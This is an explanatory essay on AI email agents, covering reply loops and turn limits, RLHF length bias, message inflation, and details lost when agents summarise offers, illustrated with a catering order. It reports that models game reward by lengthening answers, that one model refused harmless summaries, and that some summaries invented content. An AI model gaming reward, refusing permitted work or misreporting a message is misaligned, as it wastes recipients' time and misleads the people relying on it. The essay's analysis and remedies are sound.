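A turn limit for email has to cover the whole thread, so the agent must count the messages it has already sent there. Suppose Dana's agent may send five messages, including the request. If Lee's agent replies once to each, the thread ends after at most ten messages, even if Lee's agent has no limit of its own. A turn limit is therefore the closest substitute for the old record of recent replies.

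A limit of five turns per agent in each thread fails when an agent composes a new message instead of replying, because that starts a new thread with five more turns. Counting messages per correspondent prevents this, but a regular customer who places several orders a week soon reaches the limit. An agent can also run out of turns in the middle of a negotiation. If the tenth message is a revised offer from Lee's agent, Dana's agent has no turn left to accept or refuse it. Passing the thread to Dana at that point does much less damage than not replying.

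Sending limits can reduce the damage from a loop, but they don't detect it. On the free plan, Nylas allows each account 200 messages a day. Two copies of Muhammad's acknowledgement script would reach that number in less than three and a half hours, and Lee's agent could not then answer real customers until the next day. The paid plans have no daily cap by default. The other technical limit in Muhammad's guide is on requests per second, and it would still let two agents exchange about 150 messages a minute.

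A spending limit is similar. At Ratliff's 20 cents a message, a daily budget of $100 would allow 500 messages, and a loop in one thread could use up the money meant for all the others. Somebody could also start a loop deliberately. Shapira and colleagues point out that an outsider who does this is spending the owner's resources.

Muhammad recommends either a turn limit or a test for "no new information". Such a test might check whether the latest message contains a price, date, quantity or question that is new to the thread. It would catch the exchange of thanks after the lunch order. But it would have missed Ratliff's agents, which kept coming up with new venues, and Ash and Flux, which were designing a protocol, because their messages contained plenty of new information, even though nobody wanted it.

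The test can also stop a message that matters. Lee's offer requires Dana to confirm 200 lunches by 7 May. The reply "Yes, 200 is right" repeats a number already in the thread, but the order depends on it. A program that only looks for new facts would treat that reply as padding. A language model could probably recognise it as a confirmation, but then the decision to stop would again depend on a model's judgement.

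A rule against answering messages that only say thanks is narrower and therefore safer. Some evidence suggests that it targets the right messages. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalls letting copies of the Claude model talk to each other with no set task. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and philosophy and then to "spirals of gratitude". These were laboratory chats, and an agent with an order to place has more to talk about, but it may have little left to discuss once it has placed the order.

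The rule fails when a thank-you message includes something else, such as the question in "Thank you! Would you like to see our dessert menu?" An agent trained to be helpful may add a question to almost every message. The rule can still shorten threads without catching everything. If Dana's and Lee's agents would each answer a needless message nine times in ten, and the rule blocks half of those answers, R falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the average number of further messages falls from 9 to 0.8.

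A minimum delay between replies slows the thread but doesn't change R. Two agents that always reply, each after an hour's wait, would exchange 24 messages a day. That gives Dana or Lee time to notice before the mailbox fills up, although a slow loop is easier to overlook. The delay also holds up urgent mail, which matters if Lee's van breaks down at 11:00 on 14 May and Dana needs an answer before noon.

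### The cost of stopping too early

All of these rules can stop an agent from sending a reply that is needed. Suppose the lunch order needs three replies after Dana's request: Lee's offer, Dana's confirmation and Lee's receipt. Any further message is surplus. The table gives the chance that all three replies go out and, if they do, the average number of surplus messages that follow.

| Chance of answering when a reply is needed | Chance of answering when it is not | All three replies go out | Surplus messages |
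|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 99 |
| 99% | 50% | 97% | 1 |
| 99% | 10% | 97% | 0.1 |

In the first three rows, the agents cannot tell a necessary reply from a needless one. Making them less eager to reply shortens the thread but loses more orders. When they reply 90% of the time, they leave more than a quarter of orders incomplete and still send nine surplus messages after each completed one. In the last two rows, the agents can tell the difference at least some of the time. Even skipping half of the needless replies cuts the surplus from 99 messages to 1, provided that the agents almost always send the necessary ones.

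The two errors also differ in how soon somebody notices them. Ninety-nine surplus messages are a nuisance, but anyone who opens the mailbox will see them, and at Ratliff's prices they cost about $20. A missing confirmation leaves nothing in the mailbox to notice. Lee may assume that Dana has changed her mind, and Dana may learn of the problem only on 14 May, with 200 people waiting for lunch. For an order like this one, an agent that replies readily under a firm turn limit is better than one that readily stops replying. The agent could also tell Dana whenever it leaves a message unanswered, but she will probably stop reading these notices if she gets forty a day.

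## Why AI-written messages grow longer

Even without loops, the amount of email can grow because messages get longer or people send more of them. If Lee's firm receives 20 requests a day of 50 words each, Lee has 1,000 words to read. If the requests double in number and triple in length, Lee has 6,000. Message inflation is the part of this growth that gives Lee no new information. It doesn't include a longer request that mentions two nut allergies, or an order from a customer who used to find writing too difficult.

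Growth in the number of messages and growth in their length need different remedies. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) call a surge in the number of requests "quantitative" and a surge in their complexity "qualitative", and point out that rate limits are unlikely to ease a qualitative surge. Similarly, a turn limit can hold Dana's agent to five messages, but each could be ten pages long.

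### How training rewards length

AI-written messages grow longer partly because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. If raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a reward model that looked only at length would agree with them 60% of the time, which is better than guessing. The language model can then raise its score by making its answers longer, which is easier than improving them.

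*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three settings and found that longer answers accounted for most of the improvement in reward. Models trained with length as the only reward still showed most of the improvement that RLHF normally brings.

That could mean that longer answers are more useful, or that whoever judged the improvement shared the raters' taste. According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), both people and the models that developers use as judges tend to favour longer answers, even when these are not better. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that raters may link length with quality without noticing. But some of the preference is probably sincere. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one,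 and that some ask for more detail.

Developers have known about the problem for years and have tried to correct it. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes how one team sorted its pairs of answers by their difference in length, so that the reward model would rely less on length. All this work concerns answers to instructions and questions, mostly from models that are now old, so it explains the tendency but doesn't measure it in the mail tools of 2026. The preference for thorough answers also suits email poorly, because someone who asks a chatbot a question may want an explanation, but Lee mainly needs a number and a date.

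### What happened to replies on a phone

The clearest measurement for email comes from *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), an online experiment in which 126 people each answered nine invented emails on their own phones. The emails covered topics such as a school reunion, a sales offer and a lunch meeting. Each person wrote three replies without AI, three with a tool that suggested sentences, and three with a tool that generated the whole message from an optional prompt. The researchers varied the order and gave participants a short briefing on what to say in each reply, but did not give the briefing to the language model, Llama 3 8B.

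The sentence tool also had an optional "improvement pass", in which the model reworked the full draft. The table gives the average length of the replies and how similar they were to each other.

| How people wrote the reply | Average length in characters | Similarity between replies |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 302.5 | 0.582 |
| Sentence tool, no improvement pass | 390.6 | 0.676 |
| Sentence tool with improvement pass | 523.9 | 0.749 |
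| Whole-message generation | 536.1 | 0.756 |

Replies were 77% longer when the model generated the whole message than when people typed them. People chose whether to use the improvement pass, so the difference between the two middle rows may partly reflect who used it and for which emails. Still, the prompt for the pass contained instructions to fix errors, refine the wording and add any missing greeting or sign-off, but none to make the message longer.

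The researchers turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar replies to the same email were, with 1 meaning identical. Replies written with AI were longer and more alike, which suggests that much of the extra text was stock wording that didn't come from the person replying.

The longer replies did not cover more of the required content. People left out a key point from the briefing in 13% of the replies they typed, 18% of those they generated whole and 23% of those they wrote with the sentence tool. The difference between 13% and 18% could be chance. When people let either tool write a full reply without any input, about half of the replies missed a key point. This is fairly pure message inflation, at least for one small model and for emails with no real recipient. Typing on a phone also keeps messages short, so the difference in length might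 be smaller at a desk.

Only five of the 126 senders preferred to write without AI, and senders made no edits to 78% of the whole-message drafts they accepted. Generating whole messages also saved them about 70 seconds per reply. The additional text would take each recipient about 11 seconds to read, at 250 words a minute and five characters a word. The sender therefore saves more time than the readers lose, unless the message goes to seven or more people.

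### How much of it is politeness

Every reply from the whole-message tool had a greeting, and all but one had a closing. Among the typed replies, 8.5% had no greeting and 14.3% had no closing. Adding 20 characters for each missing greeting or closing would raise the average length of the typed replies by less than 5 characters, out of a difference of 234. Politeness can explain much more of the growth only if it also takes other forms, such as longer greetings, expressions of enthusiasm and thanks in advance. Some participants noticed the extra wording, and one called a reply written with the sentence tool "too wordy for an informal email".

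Politeness can also spread from one message to the next. Gmail's Smart Reply, an older tool that offers three very short answers, leaned towards cheerful ones. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) suggests that "Sounds good!" may prompt the other person to answer in the same tone without knowing that software suggested it. Nobody had shown that this happened, but the mechanism would work at least as well between two agents, since each reads the other's message before replying.

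### When another message costs almost nothing

People stop writing when one more paragraph or email is no longer worth the trouble. Suppose Dana wants to compare caterers. A second quote will save her £50 on average, a third £25, and each further quote half as much as the one before. If every request takes £20 worth of her time, she writes to three firms. If an agent cuts the cost to 10p, she writes to ten. The seven additional requests save her about £25 in total. If a caterer needs 15 minutes to prepare a quote, those requests take the seven firms an hour and three quarters, which Dana has no reason to consider. The same reasoning applies to adding a paragraph to an email.

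Public bodies have reported both kinds of growth. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which an official or a reputable outside source attributed a surge in demand for a service to AI. In almost all of them, people had a language model write the text and handled the rest themselves. Some German social courts, for example, blamed AI-written claims for much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began before the release of ChatGPT. Most of the cases involve forms, claims and complaints, only some of which arrive by email.

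Reports about email itself come mainly from the people who have to answer it. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026) repeats a Guardian report that about half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI, and that the volume has risen since 2024. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a summary of the same report, adds that, according to local government lawyers, complaints that once filled two pages are often ten times longer.

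Long AI-written messages take time to handle as well as to read. *Did This Parent Hire a Lawyer?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that American school staff and their lawyers spend hours on AI-written complaints that might normally take a few minutes, because the complaints list every legal issue that could conceivably apply. The Irish Times (2025) describes the same problem in letters to HR departments and employment tribunals, where some legal references are wrong, so somebody has to check them all.

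This evidence is limited because staff usually have to guess from the style which messages AI wrote, and they are most likely to notice long, pompous complaints. Complaints are also unusual because the writer may want to be hard to dismiss, so they are poor evidence about routine email such as a lunch order.

### What has happened to workplace mail

The best evidence from offices counts against longer messages, although it can't settle the question. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that Microsoft and 66 large firms ran with 7,137 workers between September 2023 and October 2024. The half who got Copilot spent 1.3 hours less on email each week. For those who used it in at least half the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31% of the 11.7 hours that the average worker had spent before. They replied to about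 the same number of threads.

An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered about 6,000 of the workers in more detail. Those with Copilot opened 9 fewer messages a week than the average of 164 for those without it, and spent 12 minutes less reading email. The conversations they replied to were less than 1% shorter, but should have been longer if Copilot had set off long exchanges.

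But the researchers could not see what the messages contained, so they don't know whether the workers' own emails got longer. They measured time at the desk of the person with Copilot, while the cost of a longer email falls on the recipient. Few of those recipients had the tool, since the median worker had only one close colleague with access. The results therefore tell us what happens when one person in an office gets help with email, and say very little about an office where everybody has it. (Microsoft also employs most of the researchers and sells Copilot, though the random assignment makes the time savings fairly convincing.)

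A more recent and much weaker study, ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), reports that time spent on email rose by 104% after people started using AI, and time spent on chat by 145%. ActivTrak, which sells software for tracking employees' work, compared 10,584 users in the 180 days before and after adoption. The study did not randomly assign people to use AI, and they may take it up just as their workload grows. The increases are also suspiciously broad. Time in every category of work the company measured rose by at least 27%, yet the working day got slightly shorter across its larger dataset.

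In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), more than 90% of the software developers surveyed reported no change in the number of work emails they wrote, whether or not they used AI often. Developers may write less email than most office workers, and few people count what they send, but they would probably have noticed if the number had doubled.

These studies support the claim that AI makes individual replies longer, but most of the support comes from one experiment. The evidence on the number of messages is better for complaints to public bodies than for ordinary office mail.

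### When effort no longer shows

The length and care of a letter used to show that the sender had thought it worth an hour's work. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. It works if the effort is worthwhile for some senders and not for others.

Suppose 100 people ask Lee for a quote and 20 of them are serious about ordering. Before AI, 16 of the serious customers and 8 of the others write a detailed request. Two thirds of the detailed requests are then serious, so it makes sense for Lee to answer those first. Once anyone can have an agent write a detailed request, all 100 requests are detailed and only one in five is serious. Lee then has more to read and can no longer use detail to decide whom to answer first.

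In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this effect in job applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for one-off coding jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job advertisement, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on the application. Before language models were common, employers valued tailored applications. A score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as a bid $26 lower, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. The scores also predicted whether the applicant would complete the job.

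After language models became common, employers gave tailoring far less weight, and tailoring scores stopped predicting who would finish the work. Among applications from the site's own AI writing tool, people tended to have spent less effort on the better-tailored ones.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, the ablest fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers in the model lost little overall, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. Able workers lost the most because they could no longer show employers their ability.

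The study measured tailoring, not length, and job applications are competitive in a way that most email isn't. But Lee is in a similar position to those employers, and would probably look for a signal that still takes money or effort, such as a deposit or a phone call. Dana might then have to pay a £100 deposit to be taken as seriously as she once was for writing three good paragraphs.

### Should Dana just send the short version?

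If Dana's agent expands one line into a page and Lee's agent reduces the page to one line, the page seems pointless. Status-Q's *The AI Heat Pump* compares this to a refrigerator, in which a fluid expands and contracts, and asks why the sender doesn't send the bullet points instead. Sending them would also remove two steps at which software could make a mistake, such as leaving something out of the summary.

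Dana's own words might be:

> Hi Lee, could you quote for 200 lunches on 14 May? Thanks, Dana

That is 13 words. Her agent might turn them into 83:

> Dear Lee,
>
> I hope this message finds you well. I am writing to enquire about the possibility of your team providing catering for an upcoming event at our office. We would need 200 lunches on 14 May, and having heard wonderful things about your service, we would be delighted to work with you. Could you also let us know about your delivery times?
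>
> Thank you so much for your time and consideration. I look forward to hearing from you soon.
>
> Kind regards,
> Dana

The longer version adds one useful thing, the question about delivery. It also says Dana has heard about Lee's service, which she never said and which may not be true. And it sounds eager, which could weaken her position if she wants a lower price.

Many recipients would prefer a shorter message. Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* asks people to use their own words where possible, because clear and simple complaints are easier to answer. East Sussex County Council's *Using AI to help draft information requests?* says that short requests usually get quicker and more accurate responses.

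Courtesy is part of the case for some of the added text. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, review research in which a missing greeting or the wrong tone gave recipients a worse impression of the sender. They argue that this matters most in formal settings and in cultures that value courteous email. A first message to a stranger is more formal than a note to a colleague, so Dana has some reason to write more to Lee than to the person at the next desk.

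AI polishing doesn't necessarily achieve this. In *Playful AI in Professional Email*, Ben-Zion and Lazebnik (2026) report a field experiment with 121 employees and 16,880 work emails, in which GPT-5 rewrote some messages in a playful tone and others in a professional one. Neither kind of rewriting directly changed how many recipients opened the emails or replied. Messages with a more positive tone did get more replies, but people may write more warmly when they expect an answer. Courtesy can also reduce trust when readers suspect that an AI wrote the message. Stanford HAI describes a study of Airbnb hosts in which readers who knew that AI had written some of the profiles lost trust in the ones that seemed formulaic.

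Context is a better reason to write more. Lee can't price the order properly without knowing what people eat and when they need the food:

> Hi Lee,
>
> Could you quote for 200 lunches on 14 May? They are for a staff training day and we need them at the office by noon. Thirty people are vegetarian and two have nut allergies.
>
> Thanks,
> Dana

This message has 38 words, which makes it nearly three times as long as Dana's line and less than half as long as the padded version. It could save a round of questions, so a longer first message can mean fewer messages in total.

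A drafting agent can write this version only if it knows the facts. It may find some in Dana's calendar or earlier mail, but it has to ask Dana for the rest. Miura and colleagues built a similar tool for replies. It reads the incoming email, asks the user a few multiple-choice questions and writes the draft from the answers. In tests with 12 people in a laboratory and 8 in their own work, using the tool took less effort than writing a prompt, with no loss of quality, although users felt less in control of the text. Dana's agent could ask about the time, the place and any allergies before it writes to Lee about the lunch order. If Dana has nothing to add, the 13 words are enough.

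## What is lost when an agent summarises the message

When Dana's agent expands a one-line request into an email and Lee's agent shortens that email to one line, either step can lose part of what Dana meant. Lee's agent can't restore what was lost in the drafting unless it has a source other than the email.

### The limit on what a summary can hold

Information theorists call this limit the data-processing inequality. Let X be the sender's intention, M the message and S the summary. If the reading agent works only from the message, then

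I(X; S) ≤ I(X; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much you can learn about one thing from another. A summary that depends only on the message cannot contain more information about the sender's intention than the message did.

Suppose Lee wants Dana to confirm the numbers by a certain date. As far as Dana's agent knows, it is equally likely to be any of the eight days from 30 April to 7 May, so identifying it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Lee's offer contains the date and supplies all three bits, but a summary that leaves the date out supplies none, and no later step can recover them from that summary.

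The inequality applies to drafting too. Lee could not learn more about Dana's wishes from the padded 83-word version of her request than from the 13 words she might have typed, because the agent had no other information about them.

The limit changes when the reading agent also draws on older mail. If Z stands for that mail, the inequality becomes

I(X; S) ≤ I(X; M, Z)

and the right-hand side can be larger than before. Suppose an email from last year shows that Lee's firm wants final numbers a week before an event. Dana's agent could then work out 7 May even if Lee's offer didn't include it. But if the firm now wants ten days' notice, the deadline is 4 May and the agent's answer is three days late. Older mail lets a summary hold more, but it can also be out of date.

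*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to language-model agents that pass messages or summaries to each other. It concludes that an agent with the full context can, in principle, always do at least as well as one that sees only the message. This limits how well an agent can do with a summary, but doesn't measure how far real summaries fall short of that limit. Summaries can still be useful, since Dana may read one line but ignore a page.

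### How the 7 May deadline disappears

Lee's agent might word its offer like this:

> Hi Dana,
>
> Thank you for getting in touch. We would be delighted to cater for you on 14 May. We can do 200 lunches at £9 each, or £1,800 in total, provided that you confirm the numbers by 7 May. A cancellation fee applies after that date.
>
> Kind regards,
> Lee's Catering

Dana's agent reduces this to "200 lunches at £9, available 14 May". Those details are correct, but the summary leaves out the offer's condition.

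If the agent then writes its reply from the summary, it has no reason to hurry. It might accept and promise the final numbers on Monday 10 May, three days after the deadline. Lee's agent could summarise that reply as "Dana accepts, numbers to follow on 10 May", which is also correct. Lee may now assume that Dana knows about the cancellation fee, and Dana has never heard of it. (Whether the lost condition still binds her is a separate question.)

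An agent may answer from a summary even when the full offer is in the mailbox. One program may sort the mail and pass only its summaries to another that replies. A single agent can also lose the text. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) explains that agents that run for a long time replace most of their history with a summary. Dana's agent could read the deadline on Tuesday and have only its own notes on Wednesday.

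The deadline has to survive four steps in this exchange. Lee's agent must put it in the offer, Dana's agent must keep it in the summary and use it in the reply, and Lee's agent must keep it when summarising that reply. If a detail survives each step with probability 0.9, it survives all four with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

Each of the four steps keeps nine details in ten, so about one in three is lost by the end. The order has at least five details that matter: the number, the price, the day, the deadline and the fee. If each detail's survival is independent of the others, all five survive in only 12% of exchanges. For a single detail to survive all four steps 90% of the time, each step would need to keep it about 97% of the time.

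### One news story, retold a hundred times

Some real details are more likely to survive than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested this in *Lost Before Translation* with a laboratory simulation based on the telephone game, in which each player passes on what the last one whispered. The simulation used a news story, not email.

Researchers wrote a 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, sums of money, quotations and expressions of doubt. They gave the article to a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the same model received only that output, with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. The researchers ran 100 such chains.

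On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text settled at about nine details. If every detail had a 0.9 chance of surviving each step, practically none would have been left after 100 steps.

The name of the city survived in every chain. Sums of money and quantities also lasted well. Dates survived 35% of the time and the result of the council's vote 30%. Fewer than a quarter of the percentages, quotations, durations, claims and hedges survived. Half of the claims and hedges were gone after a single step, which matters more for email than the result after 100 steps, because few messages are summarised more than a few times. Dates, vote counts and people's names took between 7 and 57 steps to fall by half. A detail with a half-life of seven steps has about a 0.9 chance of surviving each step, so the figure in the lunch example is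 plausible for the more fragile of these details.

The study did not track conditions such as "provided that you confirm". Lee's deadline is partly a date and partly a qualification of the price, so it might be kept in summaries about as often as dates are, or about as often as qualifications are.

The texts shrank from about 195 words to about 50, but their similarity to the original fell only to about 0.78, where 1 means the same meaning. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model deleted details and did not replace them with generic filler. The fall in length fits that conclusion, but a similarity score is too coarse to rule out small substitutions, since changing "7 May" to "17 May" would barely affect it.

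Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader did not bring the details back. In a separate test with four factual questions, people who read the original got 81% of the answers right, compared with 42% for people who read the final version. Almost nobody in the second group knew how many jobs the project would create or which councillor had opposed it.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also ran chains on ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly certain. All ten drifted towards the same moderate confidence. If email behaves similarly, "we might manage 200" and "we absolutely cannot do more than 200" would come to sound more alike. Anxious messages stayed anxious in 96% of chains until the final rewrite for a human reader, when the share fell to 27% and most of the rest turned hopeful. A supplier's worried note could lose its warning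 in the same way when an agent rewrites it for Dana.

The results come from one model, one instruction and very long chains. A different instruction, such as "keep all deadlines", might have saved more.

### Errors in real email summaries

The most direct figures on email come from two marketing firms. BuzzStream's *AI-Generated Email Summaries* and Aira's *AI email summaries* describe the same analysis of 628 summaries, which the firms collected in March and April 2026. They wrote 4 to 11 versions of a press pitch for each of 13 publicity campaigns and sent every version to two addresses at each of three providers. They used Claude for part of the analysis and checked by hand whether each summary misrepresented the email.

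| | Google | Apple | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of summary in words | 29 | 50 | 157 |
| Summaries that misrepresented the email | 11% | 33% | 30% |
| Summary content from the first half of the email | 87% | 82% | 65% |

BuzzStream's overall figure is about one misleading summary for every three emails, which is about right for Apple and Microsoft but three times Google's rate. Longer summaries also have more room for mistakes, which complicates the comparison. Microsoft's Copilot produced one misleading summary for roughly every 520 words it wrote, Google's Gemini one for every 260 and Apple's system one for every 150.

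Most of the errors were small. In one pitch, an expert advised drivers to keep an electric car as charged as possible, ideally at around 40–80%. A summary shortened this to "charging to 40-80%", which sounds like advice to stop there. Apple's system explained three towns' poor rankings with reasons that were not in the email. In about 5% of cases, Copilot's summaries contained data that was not in the email, which the firms suspect came from a web search. Summaries can also include content from older mail.

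Press pitches are long and full of statistics, so they probably cause more errors than a catering offer would. The firms also have an interest in the subject, since they advise people on how to write pitches. Aira's list of error types does not include omissions, which is a more serious problem for the lunch order. The summary "200 lunches at £9, available 14 May" would probably have passed.

The figures in the last row suggest a particular risk for Lee, whose deadline is in the second half of the offer. But writers of press pitches usually put the main points first, so some of the preference for earlier text may reflect where the important content was.

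No scholarly test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often the summaries in Gmail, Outlook or Apple Mail drop a condition. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) came fairly close, testing a small model that Apple offers to app developers on 310 texts, some of them emails. Another AI system judged 86.2% of the summaries to be grounded in the source. Apple's model also refused to summarise 18.4% of the texts, all of them harmless. But Apple has a specialised version for summaries, which outside developers can't use, so these figures may not hold for Apple Mail.

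Three other tests would not reliably show what a summary left out. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 206 email and office tasks in a simulated mailbox. The best agent completed 33.5% of them, but the test did not grade what agents left out of summaries. In *ThreadSumm* (2026), people rated how well summaries covered forum threads on a scale from 1 to 5, so a summary could score 4 and still omit an important deadline. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) checked whether summaries described a support worker's promises correctly, but the evaluator was told to ignore completeness, so a summary that left out every promise could pass.

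### Facts survive better than the terms attached to them

Studies outside email suggest that the lunch summary is a typical failure. *Gavel* (2026) compared AI summaries of legal cases with a checklist of 26 items. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date, which is a single value like Lee's price. It scored only 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for the three items about settlements, which have terms, as Lee's offer did. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, and newer models may do better.

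In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined summaries that one AI agent writes for another. In 36 invented scenarios, they attached a rule, such as "for the scheduler only", to a sensitive fact and scored how well the rule survived, from 0 (missing) to 1 (intact). The average was about 0.80 without a length limit. With a limit of 25 words, it fell to about 0.57, although the facts the next agent needed survived almost completely. Google's email summaries average 29 words, so they have similarly little room for such rules.

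The comparison with Lee's offer isn't exact, because these rules were about privacy. The facts that survived included times and constraints, so a bare "confirm by 7 May" might be more likely to survive than a request for discretion.

A summary can also keep a condition but weaken it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* that summaries passed between agents often turned a requirement into a caveat that the next agent could acknowledge and ignore. In Dana's case, the requirement might become "Lee would like numbers by 7 May if possible".

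Some evidence favours AI summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that 82.8% of the sentences in AI summaries of news articles were fully supported by the source. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared five leading models with human writers across several kinds of document. Readers preferred the human summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, mainly because it was more informative and faithful, although they found some of the models more fluent. But Dana has no one to write careful summaries of all her emails. Without an AI summary, she would skim the offer herself and could still miss the deadline.

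### Which errors Dana could notice

An omission leaves out something that was in the message. A distortion keeps it but changes the meaning, and an invention adds something that was never there.

| Error | Summary of Lee's offer | Could Dana notice without opening the offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "200 lunches at £9, available 14 May" | Only if she expects a caterer to set a deadline |
| Distortion | "200 lunches at £9, confirm by 10 May" | Only if the date conflicts with something she knows |
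| Invention | "200 lunches at £9, delivery included" | Only if she doubts it or remembers a delivery charge |

Dana would probably notice the error in "confirm by 17 May", because that date is after the lunch. She would be much less likely to notice a plausible error. Pandey and colleagues tested whether 15 visible features, such as length and stated confidence, could be used to tell the Apple model's confident wrong answers from its confident right ones. The test used short answers to factual questions, and the results were barely better than guessing. The model was small and the answers were not summaries, but Dana also sees only a line or two of fluent text.

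Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because readers can't question text that isn't there. Readers may sense a large loss. In the library experiment, readers of the final version rated it less informative than readers of the original rated theirs. But that sense wouldn't tell Dana that a date was missing, and readers may not have it at all when they expect a summary to be short.

An omission can also be a distortion. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counts a dropped qualifier as a hallucination if the loss makes a tentative claim definite. By that standard, the lunch summary does both, because leaving out the condition makes the offer look unconditional.

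Agents seem to invent rules much less often than they lose them. Chu checked agents' summaries for permissions and requirements that had no basis in the record. Two models invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. Even so, an invented permission could lead an agent to accept an offer that Dana never approved.

Software can check for errors too, but omissions are hard for it to detect as well. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a particular fact and one without it. The best existing method they tried ranked a random incomplete summary as more suspicious than a random complete one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. It scored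 76% to 83%, but only about 60% after they adjusted for sensitivity to wording. It also requires somebody to specify which fact to look for.

Most of these checks used small models. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) found that GPT-5 was good at detecting when a summary of a conversation had left out somebody's contribution, while an older open model was poor at detecting most kinds of error. A strong model that is given the original message is therefore a more promising checker.

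### What each remedy catches

Asking the agent to be accurate may not help. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that such a request made models about twice as likely to overgeneralise when they summarised research papers. The models tested are old, but the instruction may still do harm with newer ones. By contrast, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that restrictive prompts, combined with settings that make word choice less random, reduced distortion when models repeatedly translated a text.

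Dana could tell her agent to copy any condition word for word. The summary would then be "200 lunches at £9 on 14 May, 'provided that you confirm the numbers by 7 May'". That is 16 words, well under the length of Google's average summary. A simple program can catch any change to the quoted words by searching for them in the offer. The agent still has to recognise the condition first, and it may stop copying before the next sentence, which contains the cancellation fee.

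When Sun and colleagues restored the full requirement to damaged summaries, the share of cases in which the next agent took a forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero. But the researchers supplied the correct text themselves. When Wang and colleagues instead relied on instructions to preserve the rules, some private information still leaked.

Another remedy is to link each claim in a summary to the line it came from. An invented claim is then easy to expose because it has no line to link to, and Dana can check a distorted date with one click. The links don't help her find omissions, since a missing claim has no link. Dana also has to click the links, and she has little reason to if the summary looks fine.

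The check works better in the other direction, from the message to the summary. A program could list every date and sum of money in Lee's offer and flag those missing from the summary, including one of the offer's two dates. It would miss a deadline written as "a week beforehand" and raise false alarms about dates that don't matter. But it needs no language model, and it looks for omissions, which are the errors Dana is least able to see.

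Structured fields go further, because they give every important detail its own place:

```
Quantity:       200 lunches
Price:          £9 each, £1,800 in total
Event date:     14 May
Confirm by:     7 May
After that:     cancellation fee applies
```

If the agent overlooks the deadline, the fourth line is blank, and Dana can see that something may be missing. The form should distinguish "none" from "not found", or she will take a blank to mean there is no deadline. The form also covers only details its designer thought of. A catering form might have no field for "we can't use your kitchen".

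A wrong entry is worse than a blank one. Wang and colleagues gave agents a field that listed who was allowed to receive a sensitive fact. The agents leaked nothing in 48 tests on either of the two main models when the entries were correct, but leaked in 44 of 48 when the entries were deliberately wrong. Entries are more likely to be correct if Lee's agent fills them in from the firm's own terms and sends them with the offer than if Dana's agent extracts them from the text.

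For an order this small, the best remedy is for Dana's agent to write its reply from the offer itself. The offer is about 50 words long, so working from a summary saves the agent almost nothing. Dana can still use the one-line summary to decide what to open.

Very long threads are harder to handle without a summary. *PACE* (2026) points out that the theoretical advantage of seeing everything holds only if the model does not lose track as the text grows. With a thread of 80 messages, an agent could use a summary to find the relevant message, then read it in full before accepting a price or promising a date.

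## What agents concede and promise when they bargain for people

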